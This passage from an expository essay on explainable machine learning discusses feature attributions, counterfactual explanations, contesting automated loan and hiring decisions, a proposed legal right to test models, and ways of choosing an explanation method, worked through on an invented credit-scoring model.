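All three rows are correct. A bank that does not want to discuss how it treats people without steady jobs could report the first row, which attributes none of the refusal to the applicant's lack of a job. The last row compares the applicant with someone the bank would approve, and it attributes the refusal entirely to the lack of a job.

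Providers can also deliberately manipulate explanations. Bordt and colleagues stress that providers may not need to, because the ordinary choices made in producing an explanation already give them so much freedom.

People face a similar problem when a human expert explains a decision, but they often deal with the same expert for years, and an expert who gives false reasons risks losing their trust. An applicant who receives a single explanation and cannot test it has no such influence over the provider. Bordt and colleagues also doubt that an outside examiner would solve the problem. An examiner with little access can check only whether the explanation is consistent with the decision, and one with more access would do better to test the decisions themselves. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave any discretion to the provider would have to forbid black-box models and require interpretable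 or otherwise constrained ones.

The argument is convincing for feature attributions, whose meaning depends on choices that the applicant never sees. A counterfactual explanation gives the bank less freedom, because anyone who can run the model can check it. The bank can still choose among many true counterfactuals, for example by telling the applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision but not that a different postcode would have. Lawmakers could limit this freedom by prescribing the comparison, for example with applicants whom the bank only just approved, or by letting the applicant choose the questions.

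### Why a strange explanation does not overturn a refusal

Contesting a decision, unlike seeking recourse, means arguing that it was wrong and should be reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) work out what evidence should, by a bank's own standards, persuade it to reverse a refusal.

The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who they are, so it accepts some risk and approves anyone whose probability of repaying is above a threshold $\tau$. It does not know this probability either, and has to estimate it with a model, from records that may contain errors. Given the applicant's true features $x$, the bank should approve if

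$$p(x) > \tau$$

where $p(x)$ is the true probability of repayment for people with those features. In practice it approves if

$$\hat p(\tilde x) > \tau$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's estimate and $\tilde x$ is what the records say. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels of criticism, from strongest to weakest.

| Level | What the applicant shows | What can support it |
|---|---|---|
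| Normative contestability | The applicant would in fact repay. | relevant evidence that the bank ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Given the applicant's true features, the bank should have approved. | wrong data; disagreement among equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model decides wrongly about this applicant or a similar one. | a counterfactual explanation or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
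| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for this applicant or a similar one. | a LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

Their example comes from German credit data. A decision tree refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344 Deutschmarks, but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME also gave the amount a positive weight, which suggests that asking for more money improves the chances of approval. The applicant could reasonably object that two almost identical requests should get the same answer, and that a larger loan should not be easier to get.

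Even if both objections are right, the refusal may also be correct, because the mistake could be the approval at 1,382. A simple model from Freiesleben and colleagues shows how. Suppose the bank requires a 50% probability of repayment, and its model doubles every probability below that level. An applicant with a true probability of 20% gets an estimate of 40% and is refused. A similar applicant with a true probability of 26% gets an estimate of 52% and is approved. They should receive the same decision, and it should be a refusal because both true probabilities are below 50%.

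A conflict with LIME proves even less. In the same constructed model, estimates fall as true probabilities rise above 50%. An applicant with a true probability of 60% gets an estimate of 80%, and an applicant with a slightly higher true probability gets a lower estimate. LIME would correctly report that the relationship runs in the wrong direction, but the model is still right to approve everyone with a true probability between 50% and 70%. The inference also requires LIME's simple formula to fit the model closely enough, which an applicant cannot check.

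For anchors, the relevant rule of thumb is that certain facts are enough for approval. In the example, a second decision tree refused everyone who had a poor checking account status and wanted a loan for more than 31.5 months. A critic might believe that good savings are enough to justify a loan of that length. Ten training cases satisfied both the anchor and the critic's rule, so either the rule is wrong or the tree made mistakes. If a refused applicant satisfies a correct rule of this kind, the refusal is wrong, but the applicant doesn't need the anchor to show this. The difficulty is proving that the rule is correct, and explanations of the model cannot help with that.

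Freiesleben and colleagues chose the loan example to make the conflict obvious. They searched all the refused applicants for the one with the closest counterfactual, and they let the tree grow deep enough to fit chance patterns in the training data. The tree classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct in about 70%. An applicant assessed by such a model would do better to challenge its overall accuracy, if the bank had to disclose it.

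### Evidence that can justify a reversal

One kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers with which it starts, and different choices can lead to models that are about equally accurate overall but judge some applicants differently. Suppose a bank trains 100 such models, and 60 refuse an applicant while 40 approve. If the correct decision is refusal, 40% of the models are wrong, and if it is approval, 60% are wrong. Either way, a model chosen at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this applicant. In general,

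$$\Pr(\text{wrong decision}) \ge \min\{\text{share that approve},\ \text{share that refuse}\}$$

provided that the applicant's data are correct and the bank had no good reason to prefer the model it used.

This guaranteed chance of error can never be higher than 50%, so disagreement alone cannot prove that a refusal is probably wrong. The figure can also understate the applicant's case. If 90 of 100 models approve and the bank used one of the ten that refuse, the guaranteed chance of error is only 10%. Agreement among the models doesn't prove that a refusal is right either, since they all learned from the same data. Freiesleben and colleagues consider multiplicity a possible basis for reversing a refusal, but it seems better suited to deciding which cases a person should review.

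An applicant has a much stronger case if the bank used wrong data, such as an outdated employment record or a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If the refused applicant with savings can prove that they had a steady job all along, the loan model's score rises from 20 to 50, and the bank can reject the complaint only by doubting its own model. To find such errors and learn whether they mattered, applicants need to see their data and run the model on corrected values.

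The third kind is evidence about facts that were not among the model's inputs. A student whom software flags for cheating might produce early drafts or the document's version history. The flag may have been reasonable given the software's inputs, but a fair teacher would take the new evidence into account. A loan applicant usually cannot be certain about the future, so evidence of this kind is often the closest anyone can get to showing that they would repay.

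Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that extra information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the bank knows the true probabilities. This is correct if the bank approves applicants who are at least 50% likely to repay, but not for every threshold. Suppose the bank requires 80%, and a group of applicants has an average probability of 81%, so it approves them all. New information divides them into halves with probabilities of 79% and 83%. The bank now refuses the first half, most of whom would have repaid, so it makes more mistakes. However, if the threshold correctly reflects the cost of each kind of mistake, extra information cannot increase the expected cost.

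The bank rarely has a second model that includes the new facts, so the applicant usually has to argue that these facts matter enough to change the decision, and the two sides negotiate.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people access to all three kinds of evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover new facts, and under the recital on automated decisions, companies should correct inaccurate data and minimize errors. They also say companies should not treat explanations alone as an adequate effort to comply. Courts may not share this interpretation of the GDPR, especially for multiplicity, since a bank would have to train many extra models. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court suggested explaining how different data would have changed the result. This comes close to letting people test corrected values, but the company would still choose which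 data to vary.

### What counterfactual explanations can still contribute

A counterfactual explanation looks more useful if its purpose is to obtain a review instead of an immediate reversal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) adopts this lower standard, under which the applicant's evidence only has to show a serious possibility of error. By that standard, the person who could have borrowed 1,382 Deutschmarks but not 1,344 has a good claim to a review.

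The clearest case is discrimination. If an employer's model rejected an applicant but would have offered an interview had the applicant been white, with everything else unchanged, the applicant has strong grounds for a complaint. This is true even if race was not the main reason, or if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would also have led to an interview. An employer that reports only the smallest change could therefore conceal the effect of race. Counterfactuals that help people contest a decision also tend to differ from those that help with recourse, because people cannot change their race or age.

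Discrimination may appear only when characteristics are changed in combination. A model that rejects an applicant might still reject them if just their race or just their sex were different, but accept them if both were. With five yes/no characteristics that the employer must not use, there are 31 combinations to check, and each additional characteristic roughly doubles the number.

The applicant often needs other evidence as well. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him because of his answers to personality tests. A counterfactual could have shown that better test results would have earned him an interview. He also needed to show that his illness had affected the results and was irrelevant to the work, and he could use reports from previous jobs to support this. Another applicant with the same counterfactual but worse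 reports might have no case.

Expert knowledge can be just as important when a generally accurate model is wrong about an unusual person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for a vegan patient. The counterfactual explanation is that a different diet would have lowered the predicted risk. This is reasonable for most people, since vegan diets often contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause fatigue. But this patient has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Only someone who knows this could recognize the mistake from the explanation.

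Counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to find errors in the data. If a bank has recorded someone's debts incorrectly, a counterfactual about debts might reveal the error, but one about income would not. Showing people their records is simpler and more reliable, and Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend it.

Huang and Grote therefore conclude that a single counterfactual from the provider is seldom enough. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from case workers who know the law, the subject and previous complaints. The limit is necessary because unrestricted questions could reveal other people's data or allow someone to copy the model. Case workers would make the procedure more expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is acceptable.

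This defence of counterfactual explanations incorporates much of the criticism from Bordt and colleagues and from Freiesleben and colleagues. Applicants still learn what would have changed the decision, but the provider no longer chooses which of the possible changes they learn about. An applicant who can choose which changes to test needs only permission to run the model, not an algorithm that searches for the nearest counterfactual.

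### A right to test the decision

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) proposes making this permission a legal right. American lenders already give rejected applicants reasons, such as debts that are too high for their income. But applicants cannot check the calculation, compare it with similar cases or test whether correcting a disputed debt would change the decision. A court can order the company to provide such evidence in a lawsuit, but most people never reach that stage.

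Stewart examined 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025. Among those with a final result, people who had obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people who had none succeeded in one of 11. In one successful case, a pattern in a tutoring company's hiring data showed American regulators that its software was rejecting older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000. By contrast, Loomis, a Wisconsin defendant, could not find out how much each fact about him counted toward a risk score that influenced his sentence, and the state's supreme court upheld the score's use.

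Detailed explanations seemed to make no difference. People who had evidence won about equally often with or without an explanation. All four people who received detailed explanations but no evidence lost.

These figures do not show that access to evidence causes success, as Stewart acknowledges. Lawyers prefer strong cases, and judges may be more willing to order disclosure in them. Borderline cases also counted as having some evidence if people could make specific, testable claims about the system, so a strong case could count as having evidence because it was strong. A single researcher classified all the cases, and one analysis lists 10 defeats without evidence while another lists 12. The comparison of explanations includes only 13 cases without evidence.

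Evidence also cannot help when the law rules out a claim. In six cases against online platforms, the people suing had full access to evidence about the algorithms and still lost, because an American law, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for content that users post.

Under the proposal, anyone harmed by an algorithmic decision could ask for access to the model within 30 days and submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data. The company would have to score them with the same version of the model that made the decision and return the results, but could keep the model's workings secret. If an alteration changed the score by a large amount, the person could appeal, and the company would have to justify the difference. For instance, a 58-year-old job applicant who scored 0.42, below the required 0.60, might find that changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her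 score to 0.71.

Such a test answers the applicant's own question, but the result still needs interpretation. If she changes only her year of graduation, her application may list 30 years of work by someone who left university 15 years ago. If the score rises, the employer could reply that the model behaves oddly on impossible applications, much as permutation importance can depend on a model's predictions for impossible cases such as pregnant men. She would have a stronger case if the score still rose after she also changed the dates of her jobs.

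A company could also program its system to recognize test queries and answer them more favourably than real applications, as some carmakers did in emissions tests. Stewart suggests that regulators run unannounced tests of their own, require companies to keep records of how they process test queries and real applications, and penalize any difference.

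## A procedure for choosing, worked through on one model

An applicant who is allowed to send a bank 50 test queries still has to decide what to ask. Developers and supervisors similarly have to choose among dozens of explanation algorithms. Several groups have published aids for choosing an algorithm, and these aids differ mainly in where they start.

### Where the published aids begin

*Questioning the AI* (Liao, Gruen and Miller, 2020) starts from the user's question. Its question bank matches each type of explanation with the questions it can answer. For example, local feature attributions answer "why this prediction?" and counterfactuals answer "how could I get a different one?". The researchers interviewed designers and collected 170 questions that users ask, of which 124 fitted the bank's categories. They set aside 22 of the rest as specific to one product and used the other 24 to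 extend the bank.

The interviews also showed that people ask the same question for different reasons. Users of a supply-chain tool wanted to know why it predicted a late delivery so they could tell whether the cause was the weather, which they could do nothing about, or a smaller problem they could fix with a phone call. Users of a tool for studying natural resources got more from similar past cases than from a list of features. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a method based on what the user wants to do with the answer.

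A follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), builds the bank into a four-step process: collect users' questions, sort them by priority, work with the engineers to match them to techniques, and test the design. The matching guide narrows the choice but can still leave several techniques. For "why?" it lists LIME, SHAP and anchors, among others, and these can give different explanations of the same prediction.

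*How to choose an Explainability Method?* (Vermeire, Laugel and colleagues, 2021) starts with the needs of the person who will receive the explanation. A data scientist uses a questionnaire to fill in a card about that person's role, background, aims and constraints. Other cards describe what each algorithm returns and which models it works with. An expert then compares the person's card with the algorithms' cards. There is no rule for this comparison, because one property of an algorithm can serve several needs and one need can depend on several properties. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) also starts with the recipient, and includes the resources needed to run a method among its criteria.

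Haufe and colleagues start from a formal problem. Their six steps are for researchers who develop algorithms: find out what users need to know, define a problem that captures it, design a method that solves the problem, analyse the method mathematically, test it on data with known answers, and only then improve qualities such as robustness. They describe three users whose needs seem alike. A regulator wants to know whether sex unduly affects hiring decisions, a doctor wants to know whether a clinical model relies on features without biological relevance, and a developer wants to know which features the model doesn't use. A single list of important features can't serve all three. For example, the developer should keep a suppressor variable, but the doctor shouldn't take it for a sign of disease.

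The checklist by Moshkovitz and colleagues starts from the claim a paper makes for its method. Its five points are a precise definition of the aim, a claim that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that suits the aim, a concrete use, and an evaluation with the intended users. They wrote it for authors and reviewers, but someone choosing a method can apply it to the paper that proposed the method.

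Sarpong and Commey start from the technical settings. Their ten reporting items for feature attributions include the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, the treatment of unknown features, the number of samples and the method's known failures. They show why these details matter with the example of credit scoring, where a customer's age, length of time with the bank and account balance tend to be correlated, which can make the two versions of SHAP contradict each other. When two methods disagree, they advise checking that both explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing baselines, then measuring the sampling error. The disagreement is real only if it remains after these checks.

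### How far people have tested the aids

The question bank has the longest record of use. Its creators carried out the whole design process with a team building a model of hospital patients' risks, and the first half with a team working on crime analytics. The hospital team consulted nine doctors and research nurses. Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, watched 12 art historians use an image-search system for about 25 minutes each and tried to match their questions to the bank. They had to add 11 questions, including what a button does and who is responsible for the system. They also had trouble telling some of the existing questions apart, such as how the system makes predictions and what its overall logic is.

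Sipos and colleagues still found the bank useful, but they tested whether it covers what people ask, not whether it leads anyone to a better method. Vermeire and colleagues refined their cards on real cases and left validating the matching step for later. Haufe and colleagues present their six steps as a proposal for the field to develop. None of these publications compares people who used an aid to choose a method with people who chose without one.

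Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, suggest such a comparison for their own proposal. They argue that users can't reliably turn their uncertainty into a choice of technique, so a language model should take the user's typed question and pass it to a suitable tool. Their example has four tools for medical images. They leave open whether users choose badly and whether the language model would choose better. The language model would also repeat any mistake in the guide it uses to match questions to techniques.

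### Eight steps

The aids cover different parts of the choice, so they can be combined. Nobody has tested the procedure below as a whole either, but each step addresses a mistake that earlier experiments, proofs or legal cases revealed.

1. State the question and the decision that depends on it. "Why did the model do this?" is too vague to select a method. The decision also determines how certain the answer must be, since a developer can test a wrong hint by retraining the model and a refused applicant can't.
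2. Ask whether a direct measurement would answer the question. Adding a suspected hospital tag to X-rays separated faulty networks from sound ones far more clearly than heatmaps did.
3. Ask whether an interpretable model would do the job.
4. Pick the method whose definition matches the question. For example, a counterfactual suits a question about what would change a decision, and permutation importance suits one about accuracy.
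5. Fix the settings before looking at the results, and report them. A bank that tries several baselines first can pick the most convenient explanation.
6. Try the method on a case with a known answer, such as a copy of the data with a planted fault.
7. Confirm the conclusion by a test that doesn't use the explanation. Depending on the question, this could mean retraining the model, changing the input or collecting new data.
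8. Write down what nobody should conclude from the result. Sarpong and Commey list three claims from published studies that attributions don't support by themselves: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by its score, and that it matters more than another feature in the world.

The sixth step also applies to the scores people use to judge explanations. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) deliberately damaged explanations by adding noise or shuffling them, then checked whether six quality scores rated the intact versions higher. Two scores that reward simple explanations rated the damaged versions higher. A third, which checks whether an explanation predicts the effect of small changes to the input, failed this test on shuffled explanations.

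One of the six was their own score, which measures how well someone could rebuild the model's predictions by adding up one curve per feature, drawn from the explanation. On 13 real datasets, curves from SHAP values reproduced about 80% of the variation in the models' outputs, and partial dependence curves about 70%. On simulated data with independent features, partial dependence did slightly better. A known-answer test should therefore use data with correlations like those in the user's own data.

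### Whether an interpretable model would do

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for the third step. It argues that people should not use a black box with an explanation attached if they can build a model that needs none.

When the data consist of meaningful columns, such as age or debts, Rudin finds that complex models often predict no better than simple ones. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more accuracy by using the results to find and correct errors in the data. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 items of information, but three rules based on age and past crimes were equally accurate. Long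 forms are also more likely to contain mistakes. If people mistype 1% of the entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

Rudin's other main argument is that an explanation can't match a black box everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the user can't tell when. Even one that almost always agrees may use different features from the model. Journalists at ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlations with age and criminal history. Developers also have to check both the model and the explanation when something goes wrong.

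For high-stakes decisions, *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) recommends always trying to build an interpretable model that is as accurate as the black box.

The argument about imperfect matches is strongest against methods that imitate the model, such as LIME. It doesn't apply to counterfactuals, which report the model's actual decision on another input. SHAP values can also be exact, although people often misread them.

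The evidence on accuracy mostly supports Rudin, but simpler models are sometimes less accurate. Selbæk and Hammer compared models by the probability that they rank a random positive case above a random negative one. On real datasets, four types of black box averaged 0.917, an additive model with one smooth curve per feature reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883. In credit scoring, *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) cites a benchmark of 41 methods in which models that combine many predictors gained 0.03 to 0.05 on this measure, which a large lender might well find worthwhile.

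Selbæk and Hammer also found that predictions rebuilt from the black boxes' SHAP curves scored 0.895, about the same as the additive model. The black boxes' extra accuracy comes from interactions between features, which such curves can't show. A bank that plans to read its black box one feature at a time could therefore use an additive model and lose little understanding, and the curves it reads would describe the model exactly.

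Haufe and colleagues reply that advocates of interpretable models rarely state what anyone may conclude from them. Readable formulas can include suppressors too, although a short formula leaves fewer features to investigate. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) found that even an interpretable model can show patterns that contradict financial intuition once it includes interactions. As a compromise, it recommends that the bank rank features by explaining a black box and then build a small readable model from the highest-ranked ones. Hybrid models are another compromise. They add a more complex correction to a readable formula.

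Readable models don't guarantee better decisions either, as the trials with apartment prices and fashion stock showed. For some tasks, no readable model is available. Moshkovitz and colleagues, whose team includes Rudin, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model.

A bank can easily train both an interpretable model and a black box on a table of loan applications and compare their accuracy. It should keep the black box only if it can say what the extra accuracy is worth.

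### One credit-scoring model, five purposes

Suppose a bank has made this comparison and kept its black box, a large collection of decision trees trained on past loans. Five groups of people want explanations of the model.

| Purpose | Exact question | Suitable method or direct test | Check | Tempting wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Does the model predict well on later loans, without fields that the bank won't have or may not use? | accuracy and default rates on later loans; permutation importance to find fields worth questioning | retrain without each questionable field | "The top features look sensible, so the model is sound." |
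| Debugging | Which field makes the model look better in tests than in use? | interventional SHAP values for confident predictions in the test data | plant a similar fault in a copy of the data; remove the suspected field and retrain | "Nothing odd ranks highly, so the data are clean." |
| A reason for a refused applicant | Are the records right, and which changes would have led to approval? | the applicant's records; runs of the model on corrected or altered values; a counterfactual search | run the model on each suggested change, and on larger ones | "The feature with the worst SHAP value is the one to change." |
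| A supervisor's review | Do similar applicants from different groups get the same decision, and is the model equally accurate for each group? | the supervisor's own queries; error rates by group | repeat on a new sample and a retrained model | "Postcode has a SHAP value of zero, so the model treats all areas alike." |
| Learning what drives default | Which features predict default alone, which only together with others, and which would change it? | default rates by feature; models with and without the feature; an experiment for cause and effect | loans from a later year | "A feature with a high SHAP value makes people default." |

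In validation, the direct test comes first, and its design matters more than any explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues warn that the usual random split lets a model train on information from after its test cases, so the bank should train on earlier loans and test on later ones. Permutation importance can then point to a field that the risk committee hadn't thought to question.

Debugging starts from a symptom, such as a model that predicts almost perfectly in tests and poorly in use. Perhaps the records include the date of the bank's last letter to each borrower, and staff write more letters after missed payments. SHAP values can alert a developer to this field. If removing the field lowers test accuracy to the level seen in use, the bank has found the fault. If accuracy drops only part of the way, there may be another fault.

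Changing only the postcode on an application shows the supervisor whether the model uses postcodes directly, but not whether other fields stand in for them. To find that out, the supervisor can compare how often the bank refuses people who would have repaid in different areas. This is difficult because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so the supervisor may need data from other lenders.

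### The refused applicant in numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that the model has only four features and that the trees have learned what amounts to a plain sum:

$$\text{score} = 500 + 8A + 4I - 4R - 10L$$

$A$ is the number of years since the applicant opened a first credit account. $I$ is income, $R$ is the typical yearly rent in the area and $L$ is the loan requested, all in thousands of pounds. The bank approves anyone with 580 points or more. The average applicant scores 592. One applicant scored 556 and has just been refused.

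For a sum like this, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its points per unit times its difference from the average. The refused applicant's account is seven years younger than average, so at 8 points per year the SHAP value is 8 × (−7) = −56.

| Feature | Average applicant | Refused applicant | Average size of SHAP value, all applicants | SHAP value, refused applicant | Value that would be enough by itself |
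|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account age | 10 years | 3 years | 48 | −56 | 6 years |
| Income | £40,000 | £38,000 | 40 | −8 | £44,000 |
| Loan amount | £10,000 | £8,000 | 30 | +20 | £5,600 |
| Local rent | £12,000 | £10,000 | 16 | +8 | £4,000 |

The fourth column is useful for validation because it shows which features move scores most across all applicants. The risk committee may reasonably want to know why account age comes first. Suppose the customer service department uses the same method for its refusal letters and lists the features with negative SHAP values. The letter then gives a short credit history and a low income as the reasons.

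The letter is correct as a comparison with the average applicant, but it is poor advice. Waiting for the account to age would take three years. If the applicant had asked for £2,400 less, the bank would have approved the loan at once. The letter doesn't mention this because the applicant already asked for less than average, so the loan amount has a positive SHAP value.

A different baseline doesn't solve the problem. If the baseline is an applicant who scores exactly 580, with a five-year-old account, an income of £42,000, a local rent of £12,000 and a loan of £8,000, the SHAP values are −16 for account age, −16 for income, +8 for rent and 0 for the loan amount. This comparison is more relevant to someone who was refused, but the loan amount is still missing from the reasons.

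The procedure begins with the applicant's decision about whether to apply again this month and with what changes. To decide, the applicant needs to know which changes possible within a month would lead to approval. Running the model on smaller loans is a direct way to find out. An applicant who had the formula of an interpretable model could also work out the answer. But replacing the trees with that formula would not improve the letter, because the SHAP values would be the same.

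A counterfactual search is suitable if the bank wants to automate the answer for thousands of applicants, but the bank has to restrict the search to features people can change in the time available, and report the restriction. A common way to measure each change is to divide it by how much the feature typically varies, which here is 6 years for account age, £10,000 for income, £3,000 for the loan and £4,000 for rent. The necessary changes then have sizes of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.5, respectively. The nearest counterfactual is an account that is three years older, so an unrestricted search would give the same unhelpful advice as the letter.

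The bank can test the search on a known answer by taking approved applications and raising the loan amount until the model refuses them. Returning to the original amount is certain to reverse the refusal, so the search should never return a larger change than that. The bank should then run the model on the suggested £5,600, and on £5,000 and £4,000, because real decision trees can behave erratically. One refused a loan but would have approved a slightly larger one.

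The new letter should state its limits. It shows that the current model would have approved a loan of £5,600 if nothing else had changed, but not that the applicant would repay, that the loan amount was the main reason for the refusal, or that the offer will still stand after the bank retrains the model. The applicant may need the full £8,000, so the letter should also mention the income of £44,000.

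### The same ranking in other hands

Local rent comes last in the validation ranking, with an average of 16 points. But an applicant from an area with a typical rent of £24,000 loses 48 points compared with someone who has the same income and pays an average rent. If few people live in such areas, the average over all applicants hides this effect, and a supervisor might conclude from the ranking that the area hardly matters. The supervisor would find the effect by comparing decisions area by area.

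An analyst who wants to know what drives default could make the opposite mistake and overestimate the importance of rent. Suppose that people in expensive areas earn just enough more, on average, to cover the higher rent, and that default is equally common everywhere. The model still needs the rent to determine whether an income is high or low for the area, so rent has non-zero SHAP values and low rents appear to raise the score. The analyst might advise the bank to expand into cheap areas. That would not reduce defaults, because people there also earn less. The analyst could check this in a few minutes with a table of default rates by area.

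The table would not show what happens to existing borrowers if their rent rises but their income doesn't. They might well default more often, even though default is no more common in expensive areas. To find out, the bank would have to follow borrowers whose rent rose for reasons unrelated to their finances, and compare them with similar borrowers whose rent stayed the same.
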